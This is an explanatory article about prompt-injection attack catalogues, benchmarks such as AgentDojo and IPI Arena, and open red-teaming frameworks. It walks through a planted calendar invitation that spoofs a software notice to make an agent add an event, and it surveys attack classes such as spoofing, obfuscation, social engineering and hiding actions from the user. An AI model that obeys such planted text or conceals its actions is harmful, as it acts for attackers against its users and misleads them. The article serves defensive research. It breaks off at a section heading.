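# Attack catalogues for red-teaming language-model agents, and their use with trainable environments

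## What are attack catalogues, red-teaming frameworks and trainable environments?

An attack catalogue is a maintained collection of techniques for making an AI system misbehave, sorted into classes (a taxonomy). Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A red-teaming framework is software that applies such attacks to a target, scores the outcomes and reports them. A trainable environment is a simulated workplace in which a model acts, receives a score and learns from it, and which software can reset to its starting state. When language-model agents are tested, a catalogue supplies the attacks and a framework runs them inside a simulated workplace. The same workplace can then be used to train either the agent under attack or an automated attacker.

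A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools such as email, a browser or a terminal. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a plain model answers a query in one pass, while an agent gathers what it needs, acts, sees what happened and adjusts. To call a tool, the model writes the name of a function and its arguments as text, ordinary software runs the function, and the result comes back as text for the model to read.

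Strangers write much of that returned text, and anyone who can send an email or a calendar invitation can put instructions in front of the model. Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker. A *Technical Blog* from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, January 2025) says agents are vulnerable because they combine trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input without clearly separating them, an old fault in computer security. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a system can do with its tools, and not to rely on keeping malicious text away from the model.

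Calendar invitations are a realistic route for prompt injection. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025) records a demonstration in which researchers used invitations and emails to reach a user's messages and smart home devices through Google's Gemini assistant. A few months later, SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported that the security company Miggo had found another route, in which a prompt in an invitation's description field could expose private meeting data. Google has since mitigated both.

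### Prompt injection is not jailbreaking

Many people use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which the software developer Willison (2024) was already complaining about in March 2024. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), the paper that presents the PIAtlas taxonomy of injections, distinguishes a jailbreak, which attacks the model's safety training to obtain content the model learned to refuse, from a prompt injection, which overrides the instructions of an application or a user with the attacker's text. Coaxing forbidden content out of a bare chatbot is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection, because there are no other instructions to override. Making a translation tool emit computer code is a prompt injection, even if the code is innocuous. The categories overlap when injected text asks for content that safety training forbids.

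The distinction matters in practice for agents because sending an email or adding a calendar event is a normal task for an assistant. The content of the request therefore often gives the model no reason to refuse, even though the action is wrong because of who asked for it.

Injections can also be direct, where the attacker is the user and types into the chat. Indirect injections involve a third party and an unsuspecting user, and most work linking catalogues to training concerns this form. Any injection has a delivery (how the text reaches the agent), a goal (what the attacker wants done) and a construction (how the text is built to persuade the model). Existing taxonomies differ in which of these they sort by, and PIAtlas sorts by construction alone.

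### One calendar entry, from catalogue to reward

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's calendar. An outsider has sent an invitation for Wednesday, and its description contains an ordinary agenda followed by an instruction to add an event titled "Balloon" on Friday. The event is harmless, but a program can check whether it was added.

One entry in the PIAtlas catalogue covers text that imitates a software status or error message. It belongs to the class of structural spoofing, which contains attacks that disguise where a text comes from. The entry consists of a name, a place in the taxonomy, a definition and an example. It is reusable because none of these mention calendars or balloons.

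The user task (summarise the week) and the injection task (add "Balloon") form a scenario in a given environment. The scenario becomes a test case once the invitation's description field contains a specific attack, written by a person or a model. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes an automated attacker that gives a language model the catalogue entry, the user's request and the attacker's goal, and asks for one short line that fits all three. In the calendar example, the line would look like a notice from the calendar software that presents the Friday event as the fix for a problem.

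The assistant receives the request and calls a function that reads the calendar. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reproduces such a run for a one-day version of the task. In that run, the environment returns each event as a list of fields, including the description, location and participants. The planted line arrives in the same format as the description of the weekly team meeting. The assistant can then write its summary, call the function that creates events, or do both.

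A **checker** is a program or model that decides from the agent's actions whether a task was carried out. The calendar case needs one check for each task. The first compares the summary with the real events, and the second looks for "Balloon" in Friday's calendar after the run. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary programs for both, which examine the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run. It avoids using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

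The two checks allow four outcomes:

| Summary correct? | "Balloon" added? | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | No |

The standard measures are averages over many scenarios. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tests or scenarios in which the attack achieves its goal. Utility under attack is the share in which the agent still completes the user task. Debenedetti and colleagues also require that there be no adversarial side effects, so the second row counts only towards ASR. Without that condition, it would count towards both measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present.

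The bottom row of the table shows why utility should be reported alongside ASR. An agent too weak to read the calendar will also fail to add the balloon, so its ASR will look excellent. In preliminary runs for *AutoDojo* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of the cases in one AgentDojo suite. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack, and thought weaker models' incompetence might partly explain this.

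An ASR also means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. In CAISI's tests of five injection tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would have raised the average to almost 100%, so some combinations of attack and task must have kept failing when CAISI repeated them. Damianakis and Psounis use ASR@k in their AutoPI work for the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once within *k* attempts.

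**The reward.** So far this is only a test. Turning it into training requires reinforcement learning, in which, as the research organisation Epoch AI describes it, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the scores are used to update the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. One complete attempt is a rollout, and its score is the reward. Suppose the software resets the calendar and runs the same test case eight times. In five rollouts the assistant summarises the week and leaves Friday unchanged, so it gets a reward of 1. In the other three it adds the balloon and gets 0. The update makes the choices in the five successful rollouts more likely and those in the other three less likely. An automated attacker can train on the same rollouts with the reward reversed, so that it is rewarded when the balloon appears and the update changes how it writes the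 planted line. The assistant's reward should check for the summary as well as the balloon, because otherwise an assistant that never opened the calendar would also get 1.

### Where the ideas came from

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Earlier work had relied on people for this job. Half a million questions from an attacker with no special training drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40% in the most aggressive setting, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible". This was an early case of mode collapse, the tendency of an attacker in training to settle on a few techniques that work. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced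 the concept of indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. It also presented the first taxonomy of indirect prompt injection, sorted by threats such as fraud, malware and information theft.

### AgentDojo

Much of the later evidence comes from two benchmarks. The first, AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, simulates four workplaces with 74 tools between them. The workplaces are stateful, so an event that an agent adds to the calendar stays there, and later tool calls return it. Placeholders in the data mark where an attack can go, and a researcher adds an attack by writing a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder. The framework therefore accepts both static attacks, which are fixed in advance, and adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises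 after seeing how the target responds.

Within each suite, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task. Version 1.2.2, the one Damianakis and Psounis attack with AutoPI, breaks down like this:

| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 14 | 560 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
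| Total | 97 | 35 | 949 |

The original release of AgentDojo had 629 scenarios. All of the growth since then has been in Workspace, which started with six injection tasks. Some of the added tasks, which involve mass data theft, came from *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified copy of the benchmark by the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

Workspace now supplies 59% of the scenarios, so an average over the whole benchmark is largely a Workspace figure. *AutoDojo* leaves Workspace out because it is the suite with the many double failures, so two papers that both report "ASR on AgentDojo" may cover rather different sets of tasks.

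### IPI Arena

IPI Arena began as a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first edition, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The 41 scenarios cover tool use (18), coding (15) and computer use (8), in which the agent operates a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

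Each scenario starts partway through a conversation that the designers wrote in advance, leaving one place for the attacker's text. The agent has one turn, in which it can call several tools. In the calendar example, the user's request and the call to the calendar would already be written, and the attacker would fill in Wednesday's description. The harmful actions are closely related to the agent's current task. For an agent triaging email, for instance, one such action is marking a message about a contract deadline as read.

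Most scenarios also require concealment, which AgentDojo does not. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scores the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hides what happened. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 use both judges. Here, the agent would have to add the balloon and also not mention it in the summary. The requirement is sensible because users mostly read the final reply, not the log of tool calls, but it means an attack counts as a failure if the agent carries it out and then openly reports it. It also relies on a language-model judge, which AgentDojo's designers avoided.

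Attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count all attempts, including the many that participants never submitted for judging. Across all models, the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the roughly 272,000 attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Neither percentage can be compared with the share of scenarios that a persistent attacker eventually breaks.

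The public release contains the scenarios but only 95 of the successful attack texts, so outsiders mostly have to supply their own attacks. Damianakis and Psounis run AutoPI adaptively on the released scenarios and count a scenario as broken only when every criterion passes. They note that Anthropic and Google instead replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition in their own reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026, and Dziemian and colleagues had planned new scenarios for each round. A developer's "IPI Arena" result may therefore not refer to the 41 released scenarios.

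Participants could read the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems too strong, because although the information makes each attempt easier, a better attacker who also had it could still find injections that these 464 people missed.

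## How do catalogues sort attacks, and why do they disagree?

There are at least six ways to describe the planted calendar invitation, and published catalogues sort attacks by all of them, often by several at once.

| Axis | What it records | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | How the text reaches the agent | The description field of an invitation |
| Goal | What the attacker wants done | An extra event on Friday |
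| Construction | How the text is built to persuade the model | An imitation of a software notice |
| Search method | How the attacker found the wording | A language model wrote it from a catalogue entry |
| Access | What the attacker knows and can touch | Can send invitations, cannot see inside the model |
| Stage | Where the step falls in a longer attack | Entry and final action in one step |

For Damianakis and Psounis, delivery includes the channel, the modality (text, image or speech), rendering tricks such as white type on a white page, and the way an attacker spreads a request over several turns of conversation. Search methods range from writing attacks by hand to optimising them with the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output.

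Shahriar and colleagues sort attackers' access into three grades that are standard in security. A black-box attacker can only query the system and watch its outputs. A gray-box attacker also knows something about its internals, such as the list of tools, and a white-box attacker has the model's weights or gradients. Most attacks in the literature they surveyed need only black-box access. The calendar attacker has even less access in one respect, since an outsider who sends an invitation never sees the summary.

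Catalogues use "stage" in two senses. The 2026 promptware kill chain divides the attacker's progress into seven stages, from initial access to the final objective. Shahriar and colleagues divide the agent's working loop into eight stages, from perceiving the request to reflecting on the result, and ask which of them an attack disrupts. Attacks usually target reasoning and the choice of the next action.

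### OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains two relevant top-ten lists. OWASP (2026) published the current one for language-model applications in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Misinformation and unbounded consumption are also on the list, and neither needs an attacker. The list covers risks to an application, with a small attack taxonomy inside its first entry. Damianakis and Psounis read that entry as describing an injection by the surface it arrives on, how it propagates and how the attacker encodes it, of which only the encoding concerns how the attack is built.

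The ranking does not follow the number of recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners again put prompt injection first, although relatively few recorded incidents involve it. The numbering also changes between editions. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces the earlier list, in which LLM03 is supply chain and LLM06 is excessive agency. Excessive agency is now third, so a finding tagged "LLM03" is ambiguous without the edition's year.

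The top risk in OWASP's December 2025 list for agentic applications is agent goal hijacking (ASI01), according to CIRCL. OWASP also lists memory and context poisoning, as ASI06. Goal hijacking is the outcome of an attack and memory poisoning is a way to achieve it, so one attack can easily fit both categories.

MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is much closer to an attack catalogue. It has numbered techniques and case studies of real attacks. It groups the techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's purposes at each step, so it sorts mostly by stage. The August 2026 release splits prompt injection into direct, indirect and triggered forms. Damianakis and Psounis found construction in three named techniques (delayed instructions, forged entries in a retrieval database and prompt obfuscation) and in a list of strategies under the jailbreak entry.

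In its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by both the attacker's objective and the capability the attack requires. For generative AI, the objectives are availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and misuse enablement. Indirect prompt injection falls under resource control, the ability to manipulate material the model will read. The taxonomy also covers attacks on training data and on the model itself, which an injection catalogue would leave out.

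Applying each scheme's categories to the invitation gives these labels:

| Scheme | Label for the invitation | A change that would alter the label |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, language-model list | Prompt injection: indirect, through tool output, single-shot, plain text | Encoding the instruction |
| OWASP, agentic list | Agent goal hijacking | Planting the instruction in the agent's memory, which adds memory poisoning |
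| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then agent tool invocation | Delaying the action until a later message |
| NIST | Integrity violation through indirect prompt injection | Asking for private meeting details, which makes it a privacy compromise |
| PIAtlas | Structural spoofing (imitated status or error message), plus a plain command | Presenting the request as a colleague's, in ordinary prose |

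All of these labels are correct, and they differ because the schemes serve people with different jobs. An OWASP reviewer might record a second finding, excessive agency, because the assistant only needs to summarise the calendar but can also write to it. That finding is about the assistant's design and would apply even if nobody had sent the invitation.

In 2024 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Slack's AI assistant. The planted text imitated a system error and offered a link to log in again, and the link carried private data out. Damianakis and Psounis place this text in the same entry as the imitated calendar notice, but under NIST's objectives the Slack attack is a privacy compromise and the calendar attack is an integrity violation.

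Some of the disagreement is only about words. OWASP treats a jailbreak as a prompt injection aimed at safety violations, while ATLAS lists it as a separate technique. ATLAS counts visually hidden text as obfuscation, but Damianakis and Psounis classify it as delivery because the model still receives ordinary text. Technique counts are also hard to compare, because catalogues differ in scope and level of detail. The chart in CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* names more than 185 techniques and PIAtlas names 34, but the chart covers injection paths as well as prompting methods, and PIAtlas has another 131 entries one level down.

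OWASP also offers a crosswalk that, according to its *Resources Library*, connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to established industry frameworks. This is useful for compliance, and red-teaming tools attach such labels to their results. But a crosswalk cannot restore details that nobody recorded, so a reader who sees only "LLM01" cannot tell whether the attacker forged an error message or posed as the user's manager.

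### How PIAtlas derives its classes

Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas to record that. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask which other parts of the text could make the model comply. They assume that a model makes six decisions about an instruction it finds, each based on a different part of the text, and they define one class for each part.

| Assumed decision | Part of the text | Class | Techniques |
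|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an instruction and rank it against others | The instruction itself | Instruction manipulation | 7, such as cancelling earlier instructions |
| Attribute the text to a source | The apparent source | Structural spoofing | 5, such as counterfeit tool results |
| Read the text | Its legibility | Obfuscation | 8, such as encoding or translation |
| Weigh the reasons for complying | The reason given | Social engineering | 7, such as claimed authority |
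| Judge the request in its situation | The situation | Scenario framing | 4, such as personas and fiction |
| Choose the form of the response | The form demanded | Output coercion | 3, such as a ban on refusing |

The six decisions are a simplified account of behaviour. Damianakis and Psounis do not claim that a neural network contains six corresponding steps. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec addresses every decision except legibility. This is modest support, since the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, not how they process text.

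A technique is one way of changing the part of an attack that its class covers. A single criterion divides each class into techniques. Structural spoofing techniques differ in which trusted element the text imitates, and social engineering techniques differ in which principle of persuasion it uses. To qualify, a technique must be visible in the text and must leave the request, delivery and search method unchanged. It must also affect the model that follows the instruction, not only a human reader or a separate detector, and no existing technique may cover it. The 131 sub-techniques are an incomplete list of examples, each a recognisable surface form found in at least one public source.

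Annotators label stretches of text, and one attack can carry several labels. Suppose the calendar line is presented as a notice from the software and also says that the user's manager has approved the Friday event. The imitated notice is structural spoofing, and the claimed approval is social engineering. Annotators decode any hidden text first, then test for the other classes in a fixed order. They test for instruction manipulation last and also use it as the default label for a bare command.

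### Half a million attacks, mostly from games

Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into PICorpus to compare the taxonomy with existing attacks. They searched for datasets released between January 2022 and May 2026 and kept those that had some form of attack label and a licence allowing redistribution. The merged datasets held 868,374 records. Removing exact duplicates cut this by almost half, to 444,498.

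The records are less varied than their total suggests. Competitions and public games supply about 94% of them, and some of those entries are not attacks. Only 2.2% of competition submissions with a recorded outcome achieved their objective. The duplicate check matched only byte-identical texts, so two texts that differ by one space count as two records. Damianakis and Psounis separated reusable templates from the specific requests inserted into them where they could, which left 63,529 templates. All but 4,663 of these come from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences.

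They labelled 8,663 templates, made up of a random 4,000 from the first phase of LLMail-Inject and the 4,663 from other sources, which span thirteen benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 read each template in a separate call, chose from the 34 techniques, and quoted the text that supported each label. More than 99.5% of the quotations appear verbatim in the template. The first author then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement on classes was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed and spurious labels lower the score. Agreement on techniques was 0.92, but the two assigned exactly the same set of techniques to only 56% of templates. The class figures are therefore reliable enough to use, but counts of a single technique need more caution. There was no second human annotator, so the level of agreement between two people is unknown.

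### What the labels showed

The median benchmark template combines two classes and three techniques, and 77% of templates use one or two classes. The classification rules partly explain these counts. Every injection contains an instruction, and even a plain command counts as instruction manipulation, so 99% of templates carry that class. A template with two classes is therefore usually a command plus one other method. The competition gives better evidence that attackers combine methods, because about three quarters of its templates carry three or more classes.

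The share of templates in each class also differs between the two sources. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates by combining five wrappers with 400 tool names. The middle column below shows the shares without it.

| Class | Thirteen benchmarks | Without Agent Security Bench | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 32% | 76% |
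| Obfuscation | 5% | 9% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 52% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 24% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 15% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that adaptive attackers prefer the classes that benchmarks neglect. For obfuscation and structural spoofing the gap is large either way. For social engineering, more than half of it disappears once Agent Security Bench is gone, and for output coercion the direction reverses. Scenario framing goes the other way in both comparisons, which makes it a little odd that they recommend benchmarks oversample it. (Covering a rare class is still a reasonable aim, but the competition does not supply the reason.)

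The last column is also an unreliable guide to which attacks work. The 4,000 templates are a sample of submissions, most of which failed. Some teams generated many variants of one working template, so a prolific team can shift the shares. All the data come from one simulated email assistant.

The finding about agent benchmarks is simpler and more reliable. If a class counts as present when at least 5% of a benchmark's templates use it, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench each cover two of the six classes, and AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, each cover four. None of the four benchmarks has a template that uses scenario framing. Four is a generous count for AgentDojo, because only about three of its 36 templates use obfuscation. These figures describe only the attack texts that come with each benchmark, and researchers can add the missing classes to AgentDojo.

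### Are the classes disjoint, and do they cover everything?

The classes are disjoint largely because of the annotation rules. When a stretch of text fits two definitions, the annotator classifies it by which part of the text it changes. A claim of authority counts as structural spoofing if it uses a fake system tag and as social engineering if it is written in ordinary prose. Only obfuscation can apply to the same words as another class, because it rewrites them.

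The rules seem usable. Across four class boundaries that Damianakis and Psounis had singled out as difficult, the model and the human annotator disagreed on only two of the 300 templates. But both worked from the same codebook, and one of them had helped write it. Their agreement shows that the definitions are clear, but it gives no evidence that models process a fake tag and a written claim of authority separately, as the derivation assumes. Damianakis and Psounis say they would merge two classes if models turned out to process both parts in one decision, and they concede that merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense.

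Some attacks are hard to classify. In the list of techniques, telling the agent to hide its action from the user counts as part of the request, so it falls outside the taxonomy. Yet Damianakis and Psounis classify hidden execution, a strategy from the IPI Arena competition, under output coercion as the "closest match". This case matters because the competition mostly requires concealment. Strings of meaningless characters, which optimisers produce to trigger compliance, are also hard to classify. They count as obfuscation, which is defined as changing the form of an instruction while keeping its meaning, but these strings have no meaning to keep.

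Damianakis and Psounis separately claim that their six classes are complete, which they call a falsifiable hypothesis. Their main evidence is a comparison with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 fit at least one of the six classes, the other 709 belong to other axes of classification, and none required a seventh class. The comparison also shows gaps in the earlier schemes. Only eight of the 29 compared most closely have a category for structural spoofing, and NIST's and OWASP's are not among the eight.

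It is a weaker test of coverage than it appears from the numbers. The same two people designed the classes and decided where each category belonged, and a category that fits no class can usually go under delivery, goal or search method instead. A seventh class would also have to meet demanding conditions. It must work through a mechanism that no existing class can express, appear in at least three independent public sources or incidents, and have a distinct kind of defence aimed at it. A new mechanism with no known defence would fail the last condition. A cleaner test would be to look for a change of wording that makes models comply more often while the request, the delivery and all six parts stay the same. Damianakis and Psounis accept that such a change would add a class, but nobody appears to have searched for one systematically.

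### Do successful attacks lie in separate regions?

PIAtlas is meant to let a tester search for attacks one class at a time. Fifty tokens (the word fragments that models read) from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow about 10^250 different texts, so a tester cannot try them all. Damianakis and Psounis conjecture that the successful texts lie in a few dense regions, one for each construction, with few successes in between. If so, small rewordings would explore a region well but rarely reach another.

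They tested this with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each text into a point so that similar texts lie close together. They instructed it to represent rhetorical strategy rather than topic, then grouped the 4,663 benchmark templates into 33 clusters without using the labels. The clusters' agreement with the PIAtlas labels was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Without the instruction, it was 0.36. Grouping the templates by source benchmark gives 0.40, so the encoder recovered something about how the templates are constructed. Leaving out Agent Security Bench narrows the gap, with 0.37 for the clusters and 0.32 for grouping by benchmark.

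One result counts heavily against the conjecture in its present form. On the ten-cluster map, pairs of templates that use identical techniques but come from different benchmarks share a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark's style evidently separates its templates from other benchmarks' templates, even when the techniques match. The clusters are also poorly separated, with a separation score of 0.12 on a scale that runs up to 1.

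More fundamentally, the conjecture is about successful attacks, but the experiment did not select attacks for success. Damianakis and Psounis present search by class as a design idea and say that only a controlled comparison could show whether it saves effort. Their work on AutoPI addresses that question more directly.

### When goal or delivery is the better choice

Damianakis and Psounis also classified thirteen publicly disclosed attacks on real products. None needed more than three classes, and many were clever mainly in how they were delivered. In one attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, a plain instruction hidden behind a spoiler tag on Reddit led to an account takeover. In PIAtlas, this attack has the same label as a plain instruction visible on a web page. A team that decides which content its agent may read, or strips hidden text before the model sees it, would learn more from a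 catalogue sorted by delivery.

An attacker's goal matters more than the attack's style for setting permissions and judging severity. PIAtlas cannot record that adding a balloon to a calendar is harmless and wiring money to a stranger is not. A company deciding whether its assistant may create events without confirmation needs to know what an attacker could do with that ability, however the planted text is worded. The checker in a test case also depends on the goal, not the attack's style.

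Sorting attacks by construction is more useful for varying the attack text. Someone building attacks to test or train a model can keep the invitation and the Friday event fixed, then try each class to see which kinds of persuasion the model resists. But an attack's class predicts little about whether it will work on a particular model, because the same forged notice may work on one and fail on another.

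Storing the axes as separate fields, rather than choosing between them, would help. PICorpus partly does this by recording each attack's placement and application environment alongside its text, but it has no common classification of goals.

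## What are open red-teaming frameworks made of?

A red-teaming framework runs catalogue entries against an agent and checks what happens. To run the calendar attack, it needs an adapter, which sends the user's request to the assistant and collects the response. The attack comes from a library, whose entries some tools call probes. Transforms rewrite the attack's text, for instance by translating or encoding it. When an attack takes several attempts or several turns of conversation, an orchestrator selects what to send next. A scorer determines whether the attack worked, and the framework writes a report that sorts the findings under outside schemes such as OWASP's lists.

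Most open tools have all of these parts but name and divide them differently. The terms below come from the documentation of four tools: garak, maintained by the chip company NVIDIA (*garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*); PyRIT, maintained by Microsoft's AI Red Team (PyRIT documentation); Promptfoo, which runs tests from configuration files (*How to red team LLM Agents*); and DeepTeam, from the company Confident AI (*The LLM Red Teaming Framework*).

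| Part | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo | DeepTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Generator | Target | Target or provider | Model callback |
| Attack library | Probes | Datasets and attacks | Plugins | Vulnerabilities |
| Transforms | Buffs | Converters | Strategies | Single-turn attacks |
| Multi-turn attempts | Iterative probes | Attacks | Strategies | Multi-turn attacks |
| Scorer | Detectors and evaluators | Scorers | Graders | Model judges |

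Each garak probe comes with recommended detectors, so a user can scan a model without choosing how to score the responses. The library has more than 190 probes. By default, garak runs all the active ones, collects five responses to each prompt and reports how many were acceptable, for example 840 out of 840.

Microsoft made PyRIT's parts interchangeable. A tester can send any prompt through a stack of converters to any target, and a memory component stores the conversation for later turns. The target doesn't have to be a model. For an indirect injection, PyRIT can write the attack to a storage account and then send a request to an assistant that reads from it. The calendar attack needs the same setup, with the calendar and the assistant as separate targets.

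This flexibility has drawbacks. In *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that PyRIT has a steep learning curve and few ready-made attacks. PyRIT now also has a command-line scanner that runs reusable packages of attacks, datasets and scoring, according to Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner*. According to *PyRIT Assess*, a page by the consultancy Rubinlake, version 1.0, released in July 2026, added techniques ported from garak, so the two libraries overlap more than they used to.

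DeepTeam lists the failures to test for, called vulnerabilities, separately from the attack methods used to provoke them. It has more than 50 vulnerabilities, each roughly an attacker's goal, and more than 20 attack methods. In Confident AI's introductory example, DeepTeam combines racial bias with a prompt injection, sends the resulting text to the application, and has a model judge score the answer 0 or 1. Most attack methods are constructions, such as role-play or claimed authority, but some are search methods, such as refining a prompt along parallel branches. Success rates broken down by attack method therefore mix ways of persuading a model with ways of finding a prompt.

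Promptfoo's plugins generate attacks from a written description of the application's purpose. For a personnel assistant, the description might include the rule that an engineer may look up only their own salary. The grader uses the same description to decide whether the assistant broke the rules, so a vague description weakens both the attacks and the scoring.

AI-Infra-Guard, from the Chinese technology company Tencent's Zhuque Lab security team, has separate parts for different targets. Separate modules scan agents, the infrastructure that AI systems run on, and the servers and "skills" that give agents extra abilities. Another module scans the open-source agent OpenClaw. The jailbreak evaluation is the part most similar to garak. The infrastructure scan looks for flaws in the software around a model, which are a problem however well the model resists injections.

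### Counting attacks and labelling results

Library size is a poor basis for choosing between these tools. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework with 37 attacks and counts nine methods in PyRIT and 19 in DeepTeam. It counts only methods from peer-reviewed papers and treats variants as one method, whereas garak has a separate probe for version 11.0 of one well-known jailbreak. The paper also lists PyRIT as text-only and without asynchronous execution (running many requests at once), but Microsoft documents PyRIT converters for images, audio and video, and CSA found asynchronous execution built in.

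Which attacks a framework includes can matter far more than how many. Wang and colleagues found that one multi-turn jailbreak method succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5% of the time, while another, which uses several cooperating models, succeeded 90.5% of the time. A framework with only one of these methods would have made the model look either very safe or very vulnerable.

OWASP's changing numbers also cause problems in garak. NVIDIA tags each garak probe with the risks it covers, and users can select probes or group results by tag. The reference documentation for one probe, which tests tool-using agents, links to OWASP's 2025 page on excessive agency, LLM06. But the probe is tagged LLM01, LLM07 and LLM08, apparently from an earlier numbering, so someone who filtered the results for LLM06 would miss this probe.

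### Testing words and testing actions

Suppose the calendar assistant replies that it found a suspicious instruction in Wednesday's invitation and ignored it. A scorer that reads only this reply will record a safe outcome, even if the assistant has already added "Balloon" to Friday. The scorer may also record a successful attack when the assistant says it created an event but failed to do so.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) concluded in June 2026 that PyRIT does not natively execute agents, model their permissions or observe their tool calls. Its *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes "I will disable the firewall." PyRIT can score that sentence, but it does not check whether the agent called the firewall's software. CSA recommends recording the agent's tool calls separately and comparing them with its replies.

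CSA's evaluation came out before PyRIT 1.0, and even the older version could execute some tools. *FEAT* (ValbuenaVC, 2026), a proposal to PyRIT's developers, explained that one of PyRIT's OpenAI targets already ran a loop that called Python functions supplied by the tester, while another recorded the model's tool call and stopped. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the current toolkit can also test complete applications over the internet or through an automated browser. A tester can therefore use PyRIT to attack a working agent, but the agent's reply may not include a record of what it did, so CSA's advice still applies.

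garak's probe for agents has a similar weakness. An attacking model studies each of the agent's tools, writes an attack and revises it after failures, with up to five attempts per tool by default. The matching detector in garak then has a model judge the agent's text output. An agent that falsely claimed to have run a command could count as a success, and one that ran it silently could count as a failure. The probe is also inactive by default, so an ordinary garak scan leaves it out.

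In Confident AI's introductory example, DeepTeam's callback takes a text and returns a text, so the judge can evaluate only text. A developer would have to include a record of the agent's actions in the returned text for the judge to consider them.

Promptfoo can collect traces, which are time-ordered records of an agent's model calls, tool calls and errors, and give its grader a summary of them. The agent's developers must first set it up to emit traces. In one example from the documentation, a support agent issues a refund without confirming who owns the account. After finding such a fault, a tester can add a permanent check that the agent no longer makes that tool call.

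When red-team tracing is on, Promptfoo by default shows the trace summary to compatible attack strategies as well as to the grader. The attacker might learn that a filter stopped its request before any tool ran, and then rephrase the request. An outsider who sends a calendar invitation can't see this information, so an ASR measured with this feature on will tend to overstate what that outsider could do. Promptfoo suggests turning it off for a first test from an outsider's position.

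A trace is also limited as evidence, because a recorded call to the calendar tool does not prove that the event is on the calendar. AgentDojo's checkers avoid this problem by inspecting the simulated calendar itself, but a framework for live products may not have that access.

### RAMPART turns attacks into software tests

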